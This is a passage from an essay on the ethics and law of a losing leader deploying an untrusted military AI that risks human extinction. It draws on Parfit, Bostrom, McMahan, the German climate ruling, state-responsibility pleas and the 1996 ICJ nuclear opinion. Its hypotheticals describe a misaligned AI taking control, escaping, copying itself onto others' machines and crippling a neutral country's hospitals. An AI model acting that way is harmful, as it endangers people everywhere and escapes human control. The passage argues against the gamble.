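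Alekseev gave Castro a better answer than the argument over wording. He said that even if the Americans attacked, it would hardly be possible to use nuclear weapons mechanically, without looking for other means. Walzer's argument also requires looking for other means, and Castro himself later suggested that there had been some. In *Castro Addresses Conference* (Castro, 1992), he said that Cuba would have accepted the withdrawal of the missiles if Khrushchev had asked it first and obtained honourable terms. He was enraged because he heard about the deal on the radio.

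Cuba's position also fits Walzer's conditions only in part. Castro had good reason to think an attack was close, and Khrushchev agreed that his alarm was justified. But an American occupation would have ended Castro's government, which is not the same as exterminating the Cuban people. Resisting the occupation could still have been appallingly bloody. Castro thought an American intervention in 1961 might have killed hundreds of thousands of Cubans.

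The exchange is weaker evidence of a leader choosing global disaster over national defeat than it first appears. At the 1992 conference, Castro said he had assumed that an invasion would lead to nuclear war whatever he advised. If he believed that in 1962, he was advising on who should strike first in a war he thought unavoidable. A leader who believes that the enemy will deploy an untrusted AI anyway reasons similarly, and may be just as wrong about what is unavoidable. Castro's loyalty to the Soviet Union and his pride in his people's courage may also have influenced him as much as despair did. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that "it wasn't worth it all", which sounded like regret. But he soon said that Goldberg had misunderstood him, as Tamayo (2010) reported in *Comments were misinterpreted, Fidel Castro says*.

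Still, Castro wrote that he would accept his own country's annihilation, and he pressed an ally towards a war that would have killed millions elsewhere. Neither he nor Khrushchev discussed in these letters what such a war would do to neutral countries. Khrushchev considered the losses to the United States, the socialist countries and Cuba, and those were enough to make him refuse. He also had far more to lose than Castro did, and a settlement was within reach.

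Castro could not launch the Soviet missiles himself, so his proposal needed the agreement of someone in a less desperate position. A losing leader who controls an untrusted AI can use it without an ally's agreement.

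## What is owed to future generations

Unlike Khrushchev, who could refuse Castro's proposal, people not yet born cannot refuse the leader's gamble. If a misaligned AI took control and left humanity alive, people born two centuries from now would live under it, probably with worse lives than people would otherwise have had. If the AI killed everyone, there would be no future people, and philosophers disagree about whether extinction harms people who will never exist.

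### Peace, a war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the greater difference is between peace and the first war or between the two wars.

In a population of 8 billion, a war that kills 99% of people causes 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone causes 80 million more. If only deaths count, the gap between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the gap between the two wars. Parfit nevertheless thought the gap between the two wars was "very much greater". Bostrom quotes his reason in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so almost all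 of civilisation's possible history is still ahead. After the 99% war, the survivors could rebuild and their descendants could have most of that time.

Parfit thought human extinction would be uniquely bad but expected most people to disagree, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this on members of the British and American public, and most did not think extinction uniquely bad. More of them agreed with Parfit when asked to consider the long-term consequences. The usual answer may therefore reflect the billions of deaths people picture when they hear the question more than a settled view that the future is unimportant.

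### How many future lives are at stake

Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. He assumed that Earth stays habitable for a billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably at any one time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. This is 1.25 million future people for each person now alive.

In the running example, a 10% chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 10^15 future lives, on top of the 800 million expected deaths among the living. This assumes 10^16 future lives, a figure Bostrom considers conservative because people might settle other planets or create minds that run on computers. His lower estimate for a future with such minds is equivalent to 10^52 ordinary lives. Even with the smaller figure, a one-in-100-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million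 future lives, so the puzzles about tiny probabilities of vast harm apply in full.

The smaller figure, 10^16 lives, is not as conservative as it seems, because it assumes that humanity would survive every other danger for a billion years. Bostrom reports that researchers who have examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% per century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that is about 10 billion more lives. The leader's gamble would prevent about 1 billion of them on average, not much more than the 800 million expected deaths among the living. For the total to approach 10^16, the risk would have to fall to roughly one in 10 million per century and stay there.

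Nobody knows whether that will happen. But even if it has only one chance in a thousand, and we ignore every other future, the expected loss from the leader's gamble is a trillion lives. This estimate is extremely uncertain, but it is hard to arrive at a small one without being confident that humanity will die out soon anyway.

Bostrom also assumes that lives are usually good, that their value adds up, and that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, Crisp (2021) questions the first assumption. Given the amount of suffering on Earth, he considers it an open question whether the planet's continued existence is valuable. If the future held more misery than happiness, more lives would make it worse.

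Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, raises a related worry about the view that extinction is the worst outcome that could practically happen. The view seems to imply that extinction would be bad even if humanity's survival made things much worse for many people. A misaligned AI could create such a case by keeping people alive in permanent misery. That outcome might well be worse than extinction, and the running example doesn't include it.

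It also matters who counts as humanity. In *'Humanity'*, the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out that philosophers use the word in many ways. Bostrom uses it for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include an AI that replaced us. He would still call that outcome a catastrophe if the AI's future was not desirable. Nobody knows whether such an AI would have experiences at all. If it had a good life of its own, someone could argue that less would be lost, but the farmer in the neutral country would still be dead.

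### The non-identity problem

It is hard to say how the leader could wrong even those future people who will exist. Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) uses three imaginary women to explain why.

- Ruth is pregnant. Her child will die of a disease at 40 unless she has a painless treatment, in which case the child will live to 80.
- Sarah can only have children who will die of the disease at 40, though their lives will probably be well worth living.
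- Clare will have a child who dies at 40 if she conceives now. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80.

Ruth would clearly be wrong to refuse the treatment, because that would be much worse for her child. Most people think it is permissible for Sarah to have a child. They also think Clare should wait, but if she doesn't, it is hard to find anyone she has wronged, because her child, who dies at 40, has a good life and would never have existed if she had waited.

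Who is born depends on which people meet and when they conceive, and a war or a powerful AI would change both almost everywhere. After a century or two, probably nobody alive would have existed if the leader had not taken the risk. So a person living under a misaligned AI in 2200 could not claim that the leader had made their life worse, as long as that life was worth living.

People who hold a strict *person-affecting* view think an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one, so they conclude that the leader has done nothing wrong to that person. Parfit rejects this view because it would permit a community to choose a cheap energy policy that causes floods and heatwaves and kills many people centuries later. Those people would not have existed under a cleaner policy, so the choice is not worse for them. Parfit thinks the choice is still wrong, and that it makes no moral difference that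 the victims owe their existence to it. Others think we have reasons to avoid such harms, but weaker ones than usual.

The philosopher David Boonin keeps the person-affecting rule about wrong acts and accepts its implications. He concludes that it would not be wrong to choose a policy that makes people slightly richer but will probably leak toxic waste in 500 years and kill tens of thousands, though he admits that this is hard to believe. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some other act would be worse for no one and has no other moral flaw. This principle applies to Clare if she loses nothing by waiting, but not to the losing leader, for whom holding back would be much worse. To condemn the gamble for its effects on future people, we also have to claim that those effects can outweigh a serious loss to someone alive now. That seems right when the loss is one person's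 ruin and the effects last for centuries.

### Whether extinction wrongs people who are never born

Extinction is a harder case because the people it prevents never have lives at all. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons for thinking it wrong. The world would lose the millions of people who would never be born, and it would lose reason and civilisation. People already alive might also die painfully or suffer mentally.

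Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can accept only those reasons against human extinction that concern people already alive. On this view, a person who never exists bears no burden and so has no objection. The loss of civilisation is not a reason in itself, because civilisation is not a person.

Parfit describes a case in which everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. Nobody dies young or against their will, so a contractualist of this kind may find little to criticise. But Parfit thinks it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what they could achieve.

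Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that people who might never exist have no moral claims. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, starts instead from a point that nearly everyone accepts, that it is wrong to create a child whose life will contain nothing but misery. The best explanation is that such a life is bad for the child, which implies that a good life is good for the child who gets it. If we have some reason to benefit people as well as a duty not to harm them, then we have some reason to create people who will be happy.

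Many people resist that conclusion because it seems to count against couples who choose not to have children. But McMahan's argument does not imply that couples must have children, because other reasons can outweigh the reason to do so.

McMahan also gives an example that makes it hard to rely on numbers alone. Suppose people could settle a second planet and so double the number of future lives. Not settling it would prevent about as many lives as extinction on Earth would, yet extinction seems far worse. McMahan's explanation is that our own lives would lose much of their meaning if we were the last generation, and that the continued development of human culture may be valuable in itself. Someone who relied only on Bostrom's 10^16 lives would have to say that ending humanity was no worse than failing to settle a planet that could support as many lives.

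### Gambling for the sake of descendants

A losing leader may claim to be fighting for the nation's grandchildren. McMahan answered a similar claim about the Cold War, made by a columnist in *The Times* in January 1983. The columnist argued that if the risks of nuclear deterrence were worth taking for ourselves, we need not hesitate to take them for our descendants. On this view, future people would lose nothing through extinction because they would never exist, whereas Soviet rule would make their lives worse.

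McMahan replied that Soviet rule would also change who was born. Most people who later lived under it would otherwise not have existed, so they could not say it had made them worse off. We may still have more impersonal reasons to want future people to be free, but those reasons count even more strongly in favour of there being future people. A leader who uses the non-identity problem to dismiss extinction must therefore also apply it to the horrors of occupation.

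Some of McMahan's contemporaries argued that people who would risk their lives for their country should accept the risk of nuclear destruction. McMahan pointed out that a soldier may be willing to die only because other people will live on. So even if a country is full of volunteers, they have not accepted a risk to everyone, including the people they hoped to protect.

McMahan preferred giving up American nuclear weapons to keeping the deterrent as it then was. He relied on the principle that we should reduce the chance of a very bad outcome even if this makes a less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not much larger than the reduction. In the running example, holding back reduces the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of defeat by 40, so the principle does not settle the matter. The leader should still hold back if extinction is more than four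 times as bad as defeat, which it clearly is when most people would survive a defeat.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka defended deterrence with a rule that would also support using the AI. He thought that when people can rank disasters and their probabilities but cannot measure them, it is rational to choose the option least likely to lead to a disaster of any kind. Holding back leads to disaster 90% of the time, while using the AI leads to defeat or extinction only 60% of the time. A real leader could not measure the chance of extinction, so the rule seems to apply. But it treats defeat and extinction as equally bad, which is hard to accept when only one of them would kill everyone. Kavka conceded that limiting the damage matters more if nuclear war is likely, and a 10% chance of extinction is arguably high enough to justify the same concession here.

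Concern for the future could support the gamble if defeat were permanent and worldwide. McMahan did not expect Soviet domination to last forever, but a victorious enemy with advanced AI might stay in power indefinitely. Suppose its victory would destroy a fraction f of the value of humanity's future. The expected loss is then 0.9f from holding back and 0.5f + 0.1 from deploying the AI, so deploying it is the better choice if f is above 0.25.

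A leader resisting a permanent world tyranny might therefore have a case, but most wars do not threaten anything like that. A country of 50 million has about 0.6% of the world's people. If that share stayed the same and occupation ruined the lives of all its future citizens, f would be only about 0.006.

### What the living are enough to settle

The table compares three possible benefits of deploying an AI and gives the highest chance of extinction that each could justify if we simply add up lives or years of life. The first two rows assume that the AI raises the chance of victory by 30 percentage points.

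| Benefit | Counting only living people | Adding 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the leader in power, if that is worth a million lives | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 33 billion |
| Preventing the genocide of 50 million citizens | 1 in 530 | 1 in 670 million |
| Raising everyone's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% | 1 in 92,000 |

The leader's 10% gamble fails in the first two rows whichever column we use. The case against it therefore holds even if future people count for nothing. It also does not require solving the non-identity problem, because the farmer and 8 billion other people already exist, and an early death would be worse for nearly all of them.

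Counting future people does change the verdict on much smaller risks. Suppose an AI with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction could protect a people of 50 million from genocide. Deploying it would save 15 million of them on average and cause 8,000 expected deaths, so someone who counted only the living would deploy it. Adding 10^16 future lives raises the expected loss to 10 billion, which would rule out deployment. But it would be very hard to tell 50 million people to accept extermination because of a one-in-a-million risk to people who may never exist. Anyone unwilling to tell them that has to give possible people much less weight than Bostrom's calculation does.

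The third row shows the largest change. Bostrom's 2026 work on superintelligence counted only people now alive, so a 97% risk could seem worth taking. If we include 10^16 future lives and assume that the AI would not make them longer or better, the limit falls to about 0.001%. The limit rises if the AI would also improve future lives, but people could get the same improvement later from a safer system.

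### Why future people cannot defend themselves

People exposed to an externality can usually bargain with whoever causes it, vote for a tax, go to court or retaliate. These checks require the people harmed to be alive at the same time as the person causing the harm. Future people can't offer the leader anything or threaten retaliation. They cannot vote, and by the time they could sue, the leader would be dead.

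Some people alive today care about future generations. Parents want their grandchildren to have good lives, and some leaders worry about what historians will write about them. But concern for grandchildren extends only a few decades ahead, and if humanity went extinct, no historians would be left to judge the leader. Future people also cannot correct anyone who speaks for them, so the leader can claim to represent them as easily as the leader's critics can.

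### A German ruling on future freedom

On March 24, 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave young people some protection against burdens that today's lawmakers push into the future. The Federal Climate Change Act limited greenhouse gas emissions until 2030, but the court ruled that it violated fundamental rights by not specifying well enough what would follow. The ruling, which was binding in Germany, gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct the law (*Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021).

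The successful complainants were already alive. They argued that if Germany emitted too much before 2030, the state would later have to restrict their freedom drastically. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* describes the result as a duty to respect the future rights of living generations. The judges wrote that unborn people "do not yet carry any fundamental rights". The state has a duty to protect future generations, but German lawyers call this duty "objective", meaning that it gives the unborn no rights of their own to enforce. Two environmental associations that appeared as "advocates of nature" could not bring a complaint either.

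Part of the judges' reasoning could help someone challenging a dangerous AI. They let the complainants sue before suffering any harm, because the law might set irreversible harm in motion and a later complaint might be futile. They also held that lawmakers must take account of even mere indications of serious or irreversible environmental damage, if they are reliable enough.

But the court rejected the claim that Germany had failed to protect people's lives from climate change. It finds such a failure only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of their goal. The judges took this lenient test partly from a 1987 decision about American chemical weapons stored in West Germany, in which people living nearby lost their case. They also left open whether Germany owes this protection to people abroad, though some complainants lived in Bangladesh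 and Nepal.

### Declarations without enforcement

The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, issued by a group of human rights experts in February 2023, go much further and hold that future generations are entitled to every human right (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023). Under the principles, a state violates those rights if it develops or uses AI systems that threaten their full enjoyment. Whoever wants to take a risk has the burden of proof, which grows with the scale and permanence of the threat. The principles also hold states responsible for foreseeable effects abroad and treat giving future lives less value than present ones as a form of discrimination.

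If the Maastricht Principles were law, they would almost certainly forbid the leader's gamble, but experts adopted them and they bind no government. The drafters say the principles clarify existing law, but acknowledge that they also develop it. Maastricht University calls them an expert opinion. *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights*, from the Basque ombudsman's office (Ararteko), calls them soft law, which judges may consult but need not follow. More than 75 organisations, experts and scientists have endorsed them, and the *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains them in about 250 pages.

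The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". Read literally, this protects people who will live under a misaligned AI but not people whom extinction prevents from living. The Principles are surely not meant to excuse extinction, since they demand strong precaution against irreparable harm to Earth's ability to sustain human life. Still, their definition makes the rights of future generations an awkward basis for forbidding extinction, because nobody would exist afterward to hold those rights.

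World leaders made a much weaker promise in the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). They pledged to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations but did not recognise them as having rights. They also promised to reduce the risks of new technologies through better governance. The declaration is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and creates no court or penalties to enforce it. The General Assembly will review progress at its 83rd session, which begins in 2028.

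The UN Secretary-General proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations, but governments only took note of the idea. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)* explains that the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and the organisation's finances. In SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, campaigners asked governments to fill the post.

In July 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published an advisory opinion that went further than the German ruling. A narrow majority held that no state may ever set aside the ban on conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystem on which life depends. The International Court of Justice issued its climate opinion the same month. Both opinions concern the environment, so a court would have to extend their reasoning to apply it to a military AI.

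### A decision taken in days

The first complaint in the German climate case was filed in 2018 and the court ruled in 2021, but a losing leader may decide within a week. Courts can move faster when they have to. Two days after the climate order, parliament finished passing a law on European Union borrowing, and another panel of the same court temporarily stopped Germany's president from signing it that same day.

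In that case, though, the law was public. Nobody can challenge a secret deployment in time, and judges are reluctant to overrule a government on defence even in peacetime. An autocrat may face no independent court at all.

Future people would have a better chance if someone already had the authority to act for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, but the commissioner can only advise and recommend, and the Welsh government does not control British defence. Liebenberg and colleagues suggest guardians and reserved seats in parliament for future generations. A legislature with a closed committee to approve unverified military AI could give one committee member the job of representing future people, with the power to veto a deployment. That member would know about the plan and could veto it within hours. The leader might ignore the veto, but the officers who received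 the order would then know it was illegal.

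## Whether a state can plead in law that its survival was at stake

Suppose the leader overrides every veto, and the AI gets loose in a neutral country and cripples its hospitals and power stations before engineers contain it. The neutral state claims that the leader's government broke its obligations, including the duty to prevent harm across borders. The law matters mainly after a failure that people survive, like this one, and before the decision, when a leader asks the government's lawyers how they could defend it.

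Lawyers would start with the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which are not a treaty but which courts often treat as a statement of existing law. A state might argue that the AI acted against its instructions, but Article 7 makes a state responsible for its officials and official bodies even when they disobey orders. An AI may not count as an official body, but the leader who ordered the deployment is plainly an official.

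The lawyers might also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it impossible for a state to meet its obligations. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary on the articles that this plea does not cover situations a state caused by its own conduct or neglect. During the First World War, German airmen and later a French one negligently bombed towns in neutral Switzerland, and the governments responsible promised to punish the airmen and pay for the damage. A leader who knowingly deploys an unverified AI has a weaker excuse than those governments had.

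The remaining pleas admit the act but try to justify it. The burden of proof then shifts to the state making the plea, partly because it is often the only one that knows the facts. This helps a neutral state that has never seen the AI.

### The tests for necessity

*Necessity* is a state's plea that breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. States have abused this plea. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium and Luxembourg in August 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told parliament that "necessity knows no law". Article 25 therefore forbids the plea unless the state passes several tests.

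The state must first show that a grave and imminent peril threatened an essential interest. It has to establish this objectively, from the evidence reasonably available at the time. The survival of the state and the safety of its people are essential interests, but the leader's wish to stay out of prison is not. The collapse of a front within weeks is certainly imminent, though an ordinary defeat may not be grave enough. In 1912 an arbitral tribunal refused to excuse the Ottoman Empire for paying a debt to Russia late, because the sum of 6 million francs was too small to endanger the empire's existence. A country that loses a war can lose its independence, so a court might well accept this part of the plea.

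The act must also be the only way to protect that interest. The plea fails if the state had a lawful alternative, even a more costly one. In 1967, after trying other remedies, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker wrecked outside British waters, to burn the oil that threatened the English coast. No government protested. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers had forced it to abandon a dam project it shared with Slovakia. One reason was that Hungary could have dealt with the dangers in other ways.

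In the running example, the leader could protect most of the population by seeking a ceasefire or surrendering. If the lawyers replied that surrender would not win the war, they would be treating victory itself as the essential interest, and every losing state could make the same argument about its last weapon. The AI is also a poor safeguard, because it fails to keep the leader in power in 60% of cases.

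The plea fails most clearly on the requirement that the act not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the government owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The Commission explains that the interest a state relies on must outweigh all the others on a reasonable assessment, not merely from that state's point of view. It is very hard to see how one country's interest could outweigh a one-in-ten chance of ending every country.

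The state's lawyers could argue that a risk is not an impairment, so if humanity survived, the leader did not impair its essential interests. The legality of the gamble would then depend on luck. The argument would also be inconsistent with the state's own plea, which relies on a defeat that has not yet happened. A neutral state could equally rely on the possibility of extinction.

Some obligations rule out a plea of necessity. The laws of war are meant for the emergencies in which a state would want to plead it, and they already allow for military needs. The Commission says much the same of neutrality law, so if the neutral state can show that the AI violated its neutrality, article 25 probably does not excuse the breach. Under article 26, no excuse covers a breach of a *peremptory norm*, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ban on genocide is such a norm, so even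 a people facing extermination may not commit genocide.

Finally, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. Hungary failed this test too. A leader who started the war would almost certainly fail it, while the victim of an unprovoked invasion would probably pass.

| Test | If most people would survive a defeat | If the enemy intends genocide |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and imminent peril | Arguable | Passes |
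| Only way to protect the interest | Fails | May pass |
| No serious impairment of others' essential interests | Fails | Fails |
| Obligation does not rule out necessity | Fails for the laws of war and probably for neutrality | The same |
| State did not contribute to the situation | Depends on who started the war | The same |

Even a government trying to prevent a genocide fails the third test, because 53 people abroad are expected to die for each citizen saved. The result could change if the risk were tiny.

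Necessity is also temporary. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States, then at peace with Britain, and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying Canadian rebels. When the governments settled the dispute in 1842, the British envoy accepted that such an intrusion must be as brief and limited as possible. Under article 27, a state must resume complying with its obligation once the necessity ends. A government can withdraw soldiers or stop a bombing campaign, but it may have no way to recall an AI that has copied itself onto other people's machines.

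Article 25 may not state existing law. *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, by Sloane, points out that the judges in Hungary's case called necessity part of customary law while citing only the Commission's draft, and that the Commission then cited the judges to support its final text. Sloane also doubts that a general excuse is wise in international law, which lacks the legislatures and courts that keep necessity in check within states. Sloane would also stop using a state's supposed right to preserve itself to guide the inquiry. If Sloane is right, the leader's lawyers may have no general plea of necessity.

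### Distress and self-defence

The plea of *distress* looks better suited to a leader who expects to be executed. Article 24 excuses an official who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. The usual case is a pilot who enters foreign airspace to escape a storm. The threat of prison or exile would not qualify, because the plea covers only threats to life. The leader could not easily use it for the whole nation either, since the Commission requires a special relationship with the people in danger and leaves general emergencies to the plea of necessity.

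Distress also fails if the act is "likely to create a comparable or greater peril". A peril is the danger of a disaster, not the disaster itself, so deploying the AI creates one at once. This is true even though the lawyers could say that extinction, at a 10% chance, is unlikely. One of the Commission's examples is a damaged nuclear submarine that might contaminate the port where it seeks refuge. The plea would fail in that case even though the port might escape contamination.

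The victim of an invasion could plead *self-defence* instead. Article 21 excuses self-defence that is lawful under the UN Charter, and to be lawful it must be necessary and proportionate. The article mainly governs relations between the defender and the attacker. The Commission accepted that self-defence may have effects on third states but left open what they are, so the article neither permits nor forbids harm to the farmer's country.

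The rules on *countermeasures*, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes in response to a wrong, suggest how a court might fill that gap. A state may direct countermeasures only at the state that wronged it. In 1930 an arbitral tribunal applied this principle to wartime reprisals, holding that Germany could not rely on Britain's conduct to justify sinking a neutral Portuguese ship. The tribunal accepted that a lawful reprisal may hurt innocent foreigners indirectly, but it expected the state carrying out the reprisal to try to avoid or limit such harm. A leader who deploys an AI that nobody can control has given up the main means of limiting that harm.

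A state whose plea succeeds may still have to pay compensation. Article 27 leaves that question open for material loss, because otherwise a state could shift the cost of its own defence onto an innocent neighbour. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea of necessity succeeded. The article sets no amount and leaves the governments to agree on one.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

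The leader's best authority is the International Court of Justice's opinion of July 8, 1996, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found no rule that specifically authorises these weapons and none that bans them completely. They held that using them would "generally" violate the laws of war, but could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's "very survival" was at stake. Their two main reasons for not deciding were that every state has a fundamental right to survival and that an appreciable part of the international community had relied on nuclear deterrence for many years.

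The judges divided seven to seven on this paragraph, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided it. The tie was not between supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the case, explains why the seven judges on the losing side disagreed:

- Mohamed Shahabuddeen thought the Court could and should have given a definite answer.
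- Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma thought the use of nuclear weapons was always illegal.
- Gilbert Guillaume thought a state could use them as the ultimate means of ensuring its survival.
- Stephen Schwebel thought that threatening or using them could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances.
- Rosalyn Higgins thought the Court was wrong to leave the question undecided.
- Shigeru Oda thought the Court should not have given an opinion at all.

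The judges said that neutrality applies to every weapon, but they left open what it requires by adding the words "whatever its content". Nauru, a small Pacific state, had argued that a belligerent violates neutrality if a weapon it uses elsewhere causes damage across a neutral border. Others went further and said that neutrality rules out any weapon whose effects nobody can contain within the warring countries. The judges recorded these views without adopting either. A neutral state could therefore cite the principle of neutrality against the leader, but the opinion does not establish that an escaping AI would violate it.

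### Shahabuddeen's dissent

In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, the judge asked whether a state's need to defend itself can ever justify endangering the survival of the human species. He argued that the *risk* of annihilation is what counts, because a particular nuclear strike might not kill everyone, but it would be absurd to wait and see before calling it unlawful.

He had to deal with the *Lotus* case of 1927, from which some states took the principle that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The case was about a collision at sea. Shahabuddeen offered four ways around it:

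1. An act that could end humanity would also destroy neutral states, so a government cannot justify it as self-defence.
2. The UN Charter assumes that humanity will continue, and therefore prohibits acts that would defeat that assumption.
3. A state's rights exist only within a community of states, so they cannot include a right to destroy that community.
4. The judges in the *Lotus* case were not considering acts that could end civilisation. A state needs positive authorisation for such an act, and it has none.

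He compared the opposite view to Herodotus's story about King Cambyses of Persia, who asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They found no law that allowed it, but they did find one that let the king do as he pleased.

The fourth argument conflicts with the majority, who held that the legality of a weapon does not depend on specific authorisation. The first argument is stronger because it relies on the accepted idea that self-defence is a response to an attacker. That idea applies directly to the farmer, whose country has attacked nobody.

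Shahabuddeen also agreed with Nauru on neutrality. He accepted that no court was known to have held a belligerent responsible for damage that lawful fighting elsewhere had caused in a neutral country. But before nuclear fallout, an army could hardly cause serious damage in a neutral country without invading or bombing it. An AI can now also cause such damage without a soldier crossing the border, for example by crippling a hospital.

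### Whether the same doubt could cover an untrusted AI

A government facing annihilation could make a respectable argument from the 1996 opinion. No treaty bans untrusted AI by name, just as none then banned all use of nuclear weapons. A state's right to survival does not depend on which weapon it uses. Guillaume argued that if the law gives no guidance in the extreme case, states remain free to act as they think fit. The AI might also do much less harm than a bomb, since in the running example it has a 90% chance of not causing extinction, while a nuclear attack on a city would certainly kill civilians.

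The argument does not help the leader in the running example, whose country would survive defeat. Even for a country facing destruction, the argument has several difficulties.

Bedjaoui, whose vote produced the result, warned against reading it as opening the way to recognising nuclear weapons as lawful. He thought it would be very rash to rank the survival of a state above that of humanity. Schwebel defended some uses of nuclear weapons but could not accept that a use would be lawful if it might make much or all of the earth uninhabitable. Even judges who were open to nuclear self-defence in the extreme case therefore give the leader little support.

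The states that defended nuclear weapons also argued that they could choose their targets. Britain told the Court that a small warhead fired at warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. A commander cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch, but can decide beforehand where it will land and how large the explosion will be. A commander who uses an untrusted AI chooses the first target but may have no control over the next one. In 1996 the Court reaffirmed that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and that the laws of war cover future weapons.

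An AI might distinguish between targets very well, perhaps better than a tired soldier, but its user does not know whether it will. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break the law. A government cannot honestly complete that check if it cannot predict what its AI will attack.

Under the policy of deterrence, nuclear powers had also announced for decades that they might use their weapons in extreme self-defence, and other governments had signed treaties on that understanding. No comparable state practice supports deploying an AI that its user cannot control.

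The lack of a record also weakens the case against the leader. Shahabuddeen relied on many treaties and UN resolutions in which governments had agreed that nuclear weapons threaten humanity. Far fewer such documents exist for AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction. A court could find that states have not yet agreed that the danger is real.

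A state that faces physical destruction might be able to rely on the 1996 opinion if it uses an AI whose effects it can largely confine. The opinion is much weaker authority for using a system that could spread to every country.

### The leader on trial

A state can pay compensation, but only a person can go to prison. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives heads of government no immunity before that court. Article 31(1)(d) provides a defence of duress, which also covers dangers that arise from circumstances beyond the defendant's control, a situation many lawyers call necessity. It has three conditions:

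- A threat of imminent death or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or someone else, caused the act.
- The defendant acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat.
- The defendant did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they were trying to avoid.

A leader who faced execution, or whose people faced genocide, could meet the first condition, but one who feared only prison, exile or loss of office could not. The third condition concerns what the defendant intended, and a leader who hoped that the AI would obey did not intend to kill anyone in a neutral country, however great the danger. The defence would probably fail on the second condition, because it is not reasonable to expose 8 billion people to a 10% risk of death to save one person.

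In 1997 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia heard the appeal of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who took part in a mass shooting after the fall of Srebrenica and said he would have been shot if he had refused. The judges held, by three votes to two, that duress cannot fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce the sentence. The Rome Statute has no such absolute bar.

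The leader may never need the defence, because it is hard to find a crime that fits. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. For a result such as death, the defendant must mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, ICC judges in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case held that recklessness is not enough. In 2014, the appeal judges in Thomas Lubanga's case spoke of "virtual certainty", and a one-in-ten chance falls far short of that.

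The individual crimes raise the same problem. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group. A crime against humanity must be part of an attack directed against civilians. Launching an attack is a war crime if the attacker knows it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians, but the leader knows only that it might. Commanders can be guilty of failing to control their forces only if those forces commit crimes, and under the statute only human beings can commit them. A leader who started the war may be guilty of aggression, whether or not they used an AI.

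The leader's position would be different if the AI were almost certain to kill many civilians. Some courts also accept less than near certainty. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, and the trial judges held that reckless attacks on civilians can count as wilful. A national court could follow that ruling if the AI killed people. If the AI killed nobody, there would still be no crime of this kind, and the leader could not be guilty of an attempt without intending the deaths.

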